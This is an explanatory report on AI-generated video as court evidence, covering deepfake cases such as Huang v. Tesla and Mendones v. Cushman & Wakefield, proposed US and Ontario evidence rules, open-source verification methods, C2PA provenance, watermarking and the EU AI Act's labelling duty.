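A court can wrongly accept a fake or reject a real recording, and *Deepfakes in Court* warns judges to expect both problems. In Huang v. Tesla, a lawsuit over a driver who died in 2018 when his Model X hit a concrete barrier, the driver's family wanted to question Elon Musk under oath about recorded statements praising the car's Autopilot software. Tesla's lawyers said Musk might not remember making the statements and that, like many public figures, he was the subject of many deepfakes (The Drive's *Tesla Lawyers Claim Musk's Autopilot Promises Could Be Deepfakes*).

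The argument was weak because Musk had made some of the statements in 2016 in front of an audience and several journalists. The video had also been on YouTube since before the word "deepfake" appeared online, as Gizmodo pointed out. In April 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's position "deeply troubling" and ordered Musk to testify, according to Michigan Public (2023). She objected that famous people could otherwise say anything in public and later disown it. Tesla settled the lawsuit in April 2024, so no jury decided whether the recordings were real.

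Washington v. Puloka concerned a real video that the defence had openly changed with AI. Joshua Puloka faced three murder charges over a 2021 shooting, and a bystander's ten-second phone video was already in evidence. His lawyers also wanted to show the jury an enhanced version, because the original was blurred and low-resolution (Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*). Their expert had used software from Topaz Labs that is popular with filmmakers. Such software makes a picture look sharper by predicting details that the camera did not record.

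Washington State courts use the Frye test, which asks whether the relevant experts generally accept a method. On 29 March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough excluded an AI-enhanced video. Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* reports that he decided the relevant experts were forensic video analysts, not filmmakers, and that they had not accepted the enhancement tool. He also feared "a time-consuming trial within a trial" about how the software worked, according to SiliconANGLE's *US judge rules video evidence enhanced by AI is not admissible* (2024). The ruling helps when a party admits using AI, but a forger would not disclose it.

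In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a California housing dispute, plaintiffs Ariel and Maridol Mendones submitted fabricated video as real testimony. They had no lawyer, and in March 2025 they asked the court to decide the case in their favour without a trial. Two of their exhibits seemed to show a witness named Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski became suspicious because the woman's face hardly moved and the video looped. She compared the two clips with another exhibit that appeared to be a real recording of Haas and concluded that the clips showed a different person. The woman in the clips had a different accent and different gestures, and her mouth did not match her words (eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025)).

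Kolakowski also examined where the files came from. At a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits were dead or unreachable. According to Berman, a legal commentator who quotes the ruling at length, Kolakowski then ordered the couple to answer questions under oath. Maridol Mendones said that AI had been used in the videos and blamed Haas for supplying one of them. The judge replied that, according to its metadata, this clip came from an iPhone 6 Plus, which is too old to run Apple's AI features. The phone's age rules out only Apple's own software, and the judge suspected that someone had edited the metadata, so the comparison with the apparently genuine recording was stronger evidence.

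On 9 September 2025 Kolakowski permanently dismissed the lawsuit but decided against referring the couple to prosecutors. She remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the time, money and technical expertise to examine them. She refused to reconsider the dismissal that November, according to Jeffrey's *Judge dismisses lawsuit twice due to alleged deepfake video testimony*.

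### How much these cases can establish

The rulings show that some people have offered fabricated video in court, that others have invoked deepfakes to cast doubt on real recordings, and that judges can sometimes deal with both under existing rules. They do not show how often either happens. State trial court rulings do not bind other courts, and none of these three involved a convincing, fully generated scene of an event. The Mendones clips were crude and showed only a person talking. The National Center for State Courts' *AI-generated evidence is a threat to public trust in the courts* includes a more lifelike version that the nonprofit CivAI made with a popular consumer model. Judges are more likely to notice bad fakes than good ones, so the known cases are a poor guide to how well courts catch fakes.

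The best figures come from a January 2026 survey of federal judges, published in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Of the 931 judges who replied, fewer than half of those invited, 15 said that someone in one of their cases had challenged a video, photograph or recording as a deepfake. Ten of the 15 had seen this only once. The survey counted accusations rather than proven fakes, and it did not cover state courts such as Kolakowski's.

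Some fakes may be missing from the count because a fake can cause serious harm without leaving a ruling that a researcher could find. In one case from the survey, an informant in Texas gave the government false audiovisual evidence that led a grand jury to indict an innocent person. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and nobody ruled on whether the evidence was authentic. The details came out in court in January 2026, when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. There is no evidence that the informant used AI.

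### The draft rules for AI evidence

The federal committee has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for disputes about deepfakes. A party who says that AI fabricated a video would first need enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. If they had it, the party offering the video would have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. Otherwise, the judge could keep it from the jury.

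A note to the draft says that a witness's testimony would not usually meet this higher standard, because someone who knows the subject of a video can still mistake a fake for the real thing. This seems too sceptical of a bystander who claims to have filmed the video, who may be lying but is unlikely to be mistaken. The note makes more sense for someone who received the file or recognises a voice in it.

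Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a law professor, first proposed a rule on deepfakes. Grimm argued that faked evidence is not new, but that far more people can now make a convincing fake (Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*). The committee is waiting mainly because courts have dealt with very few deepfakes. In the survey, 55% of judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge wanted to change the rules, but only 5 of the 15 who had faced one did.

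The first step could be hard for a defendant who can't afford an expert. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, has suggested listing signs that could support a challenge. The technology commentator Brinsa (2026) writes in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the eight signs include missing metadata, gaps in the chain of custody and the absence of the original file, and that at most two concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. The list would help challengers, but many genuine videos downloaded from social media have no metadata or original file either.

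The draft would not stop a lawyer from hinting that no video can be trusted. The committee thinks that existing rules can deal with this. In one case, an appeals court agreed that a defendant should not show the jury how easily anyone could fake a text message, because he had not connected the demonstration to the messages in his case.

Proposed Rule 707 covers evidence that a party admits came from AI, such as a facial recognition match. If no expert testified about it, the party would have to show that the software used reliable methods and applied them properly, as an expert witness must. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that courts already need such a rule. The Justice Department thought the existing rules were good enough and the new one could lead to costly arguments over ordinary instruments. Washington Legal Foundation's *In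 re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) argues that the wording would let in more unreliable testimony.

Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The committee published Rule 707 for comment in August 2025, revised it in May 2026 and then postponed both it and the draft on deepfakes until it could hear from technical experts. At their meeting in Boston on 15 October, Shira Anderson, a lawyer at OpenAI, said she did not expect any scientific method to be able to detect AI images in the future, according to Brinsa. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported afterwards that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Any rule the committee approves must still go to its parent committee, the Judicial Conference, the Supreme Court and Congress.

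Ontario's draft civil rules are stricter about undisclosed AI. If a judge finds that a video is AI-generated and that the party did not disclose this, the court would presume the video inadmissible. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported that the province's rules committee had sent its draft to the attorney general and expected revised wording in November 2026. The presumption gives the judge a clear way to deal with a proven fake but does not help with the harder job of proving that a video is fake.

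### How a visual investigator checks a clip

Unlike courts, journalists can't order anyone to answer questions under oath. Visual investigators, such as those at BBC Verify, often start with a clip on social media and try to find its first upload by running still frames through reverse image search engines. If the clip was online before the event it supposedly shows, the caption is false.

Next they work out where the camera was by comparing buildings, road markings, signs and the outline of hills with satellite images and street-level photographs. Several features have to match in the right positions, because many towns have a white mosque or a petrol station on a corner.

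Shadows help to check the date and time. If an upright object has height $h$ and the sun is at an angle $\alpha$ above the horizon, the length of its shadow on level ground is

$$L=\frac{h}{\tan\alpha}$$

In London the midday sun is about 15 degrees above the horizon in late December and 62 degrees in late June. A person 1.8 metres tall casts a midday shadow of about 6.7 metres in December and just under one metre in June. The direction of the shadow helps narrow down the time of day. Since the sun follows nearly the same path on two dates each year, investigators also need other clues, such as the leaves on the trees or weather records.

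The BBC's 2018 investigation *Anatomy of a Killing* used these methods, which can also expose false captions, to help show that a disputed video was real. The video showed soldiers shooting two women and two children, and Cameroon's government had dismissed it as fake news. The investigators matched a mountain ridge in the background to a place in the country's north. They then used buildings, a seasonal path and the soldiers' shadows to date the killings to between 20 March and 5 April 2015.

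Investigators also look for other recordings of the event. They can line up two videos by a flash or a bang, then check whether people and vehicles are in the same places. Finally, they contact the person who posted the clip and ask for the original file, any footage from just before or after it, and details that only someone who was there would know.

Fully generated scenes defeat only some of these checks, and which ones depends partly on whether the forger started with a photograph of a real place.

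| Check | Scene made from text alone | Scene made from a real photograph |
|---|---|---|
| First upload | No older footage to find | A search may find the photograph |
| Location | The place may not exist, so nothing matches | The place matches |
| Shadows and weather | Shadows may be wrong, but a prompt can copy the day's weather | Both may match the day of the photograph |
| Other camera angles | Real footage can contradict the clip | Real footage can contradict the clip |
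| Source | No camera original | No camera original |

Failing to identify where a clip was filmed does not prove that it is fake, because many real clips show only a wall or a dark road. Matching a clip to a real place also proves less than it used to. The fake video of Evin prison, for example, showed the prison's real gate.

The last two checks are now the most important. A forger can generate several views of one event, but keeping every person and car in the right place in all of them is probably much harder than making one clip. If a small event with few witnesses leaves only one video, as may happen, authentication depends almost entirely on the source.

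### Signed records of where a file came from

When a camera or an AI model creates a file, software can attach a record of the file's origin, called provenance metadata. The main standard for this metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of technology and media companies. The record can include which device or model made the file, when it was made, and any later edits.

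C2PA uses a hash and a digital signature. The program calculates a hash of the video and puts it in the record, then signs the record with a private key that only the camera maker or AI company should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The checking program also recalculates the hash of the video. If someone has changed even one frame since the signing, the new hash won't match the one in the record.

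A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it has not changed since, but the scene may still not be real, since a camera can film a screen. In September 2025 Nikon had to cancel the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got the camera to sign a picture it had not taken. The standard also provides no information about unsigned files, and most real videos are still unsigned.

The record often disappears when someone shares the video. Social media platforms usually compress uploads into a new file and may discard the metadata, and a screen recording never contains it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a Sora video with C2PA metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. An investigator therefore usually needs the original file to see the record, and only a cooperative source can provide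 that file.

### Invisible watermarks

An invisible watermark is in the picture itself, so it can survive when the metadata does not. In a simple version, a secret key assigns $+1$ or $-1$ to every pixel, and the program changes the pixel's brightness by that amount on a scale from 0 to 255. Nobody can see so small a change. To look for the watermark, a detector with the key calculates

$$s=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})\,w_i$$

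Here $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average brightness, $w_i$ is the secret $+1$ or $-1$, and $n$ is the number of pixels. The score $s$ is close to 1 in a marked picture and close to 0 in an unmarked one, where the positive and negative terms almost cancel. A frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels has 921,600 pixels, so if brightness typically varies by about 50 levels, chance moves $s$ by only about $50/\sqrt{921{,}600}\approx0.05$. A score of 1 is therefore very unlikely to be an accident.

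Cropping or resizing would ruin this simple version because the pixels would no longer line up with the key. Google's SynthID, the watermark that exposed the fake picture of a couple in the French riots, uses trained networks to add and find a pattern that can survive ordinary editing and compression. Heavy editing can still weaken the pattern, and some people remove watermarks deliberately. Finding a watermark is therefore strong evidence that a particular company's model made or altered a clip, but its absence is only weak evidence that the clip is real.

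Someone checking a video for a watermark also needs the right detector. At the Boston meeting, Anderson said that each company has its own watermarking system, so there is no universal way to check a file. She expected these systems to improve but never become completely reliable.

Open-weight models weaken both methods because the user controls the software. A hosted service can sign and watermark every video before the customer gets it, but someone who runs CogVideoX or HunyuanVideo at home can skip both steps. Researchers have built watermarks into a model's decoder so that every picture contains one, but a user with the weights can retrain or replace the decoder. Marks therefore mostly identify AI videos made by people who use commercial tools and do not try to hide it. Signing real footage doesn't require the forger's cooperation, but it helps only people whose cameras can do it.

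### The EU's labelling duty

The European Union now requires such marks by law. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, companies that provide AI systems must mark generated video in a form that software can read and detect, as far as this is technically feasible. A deal that EU negotiators reached in May 2026 gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

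Anyone who publishes an AI deepfake must say that it is artificial. Works that are obviously artistic or satirical need only a notice that does not spoil them. The law defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. This definition clearly covers a fake video of a minister or a known street, but it is less clear whether it covers an invented stranger in an invented town.

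The marking duty also applies to developers of open-weight models, but the law can't stop users from switching the mark off at home. The duty to disclose deepfakes does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. Even where it applies, a person who wants to deceive a court or a newsroom has reason to ignore it.
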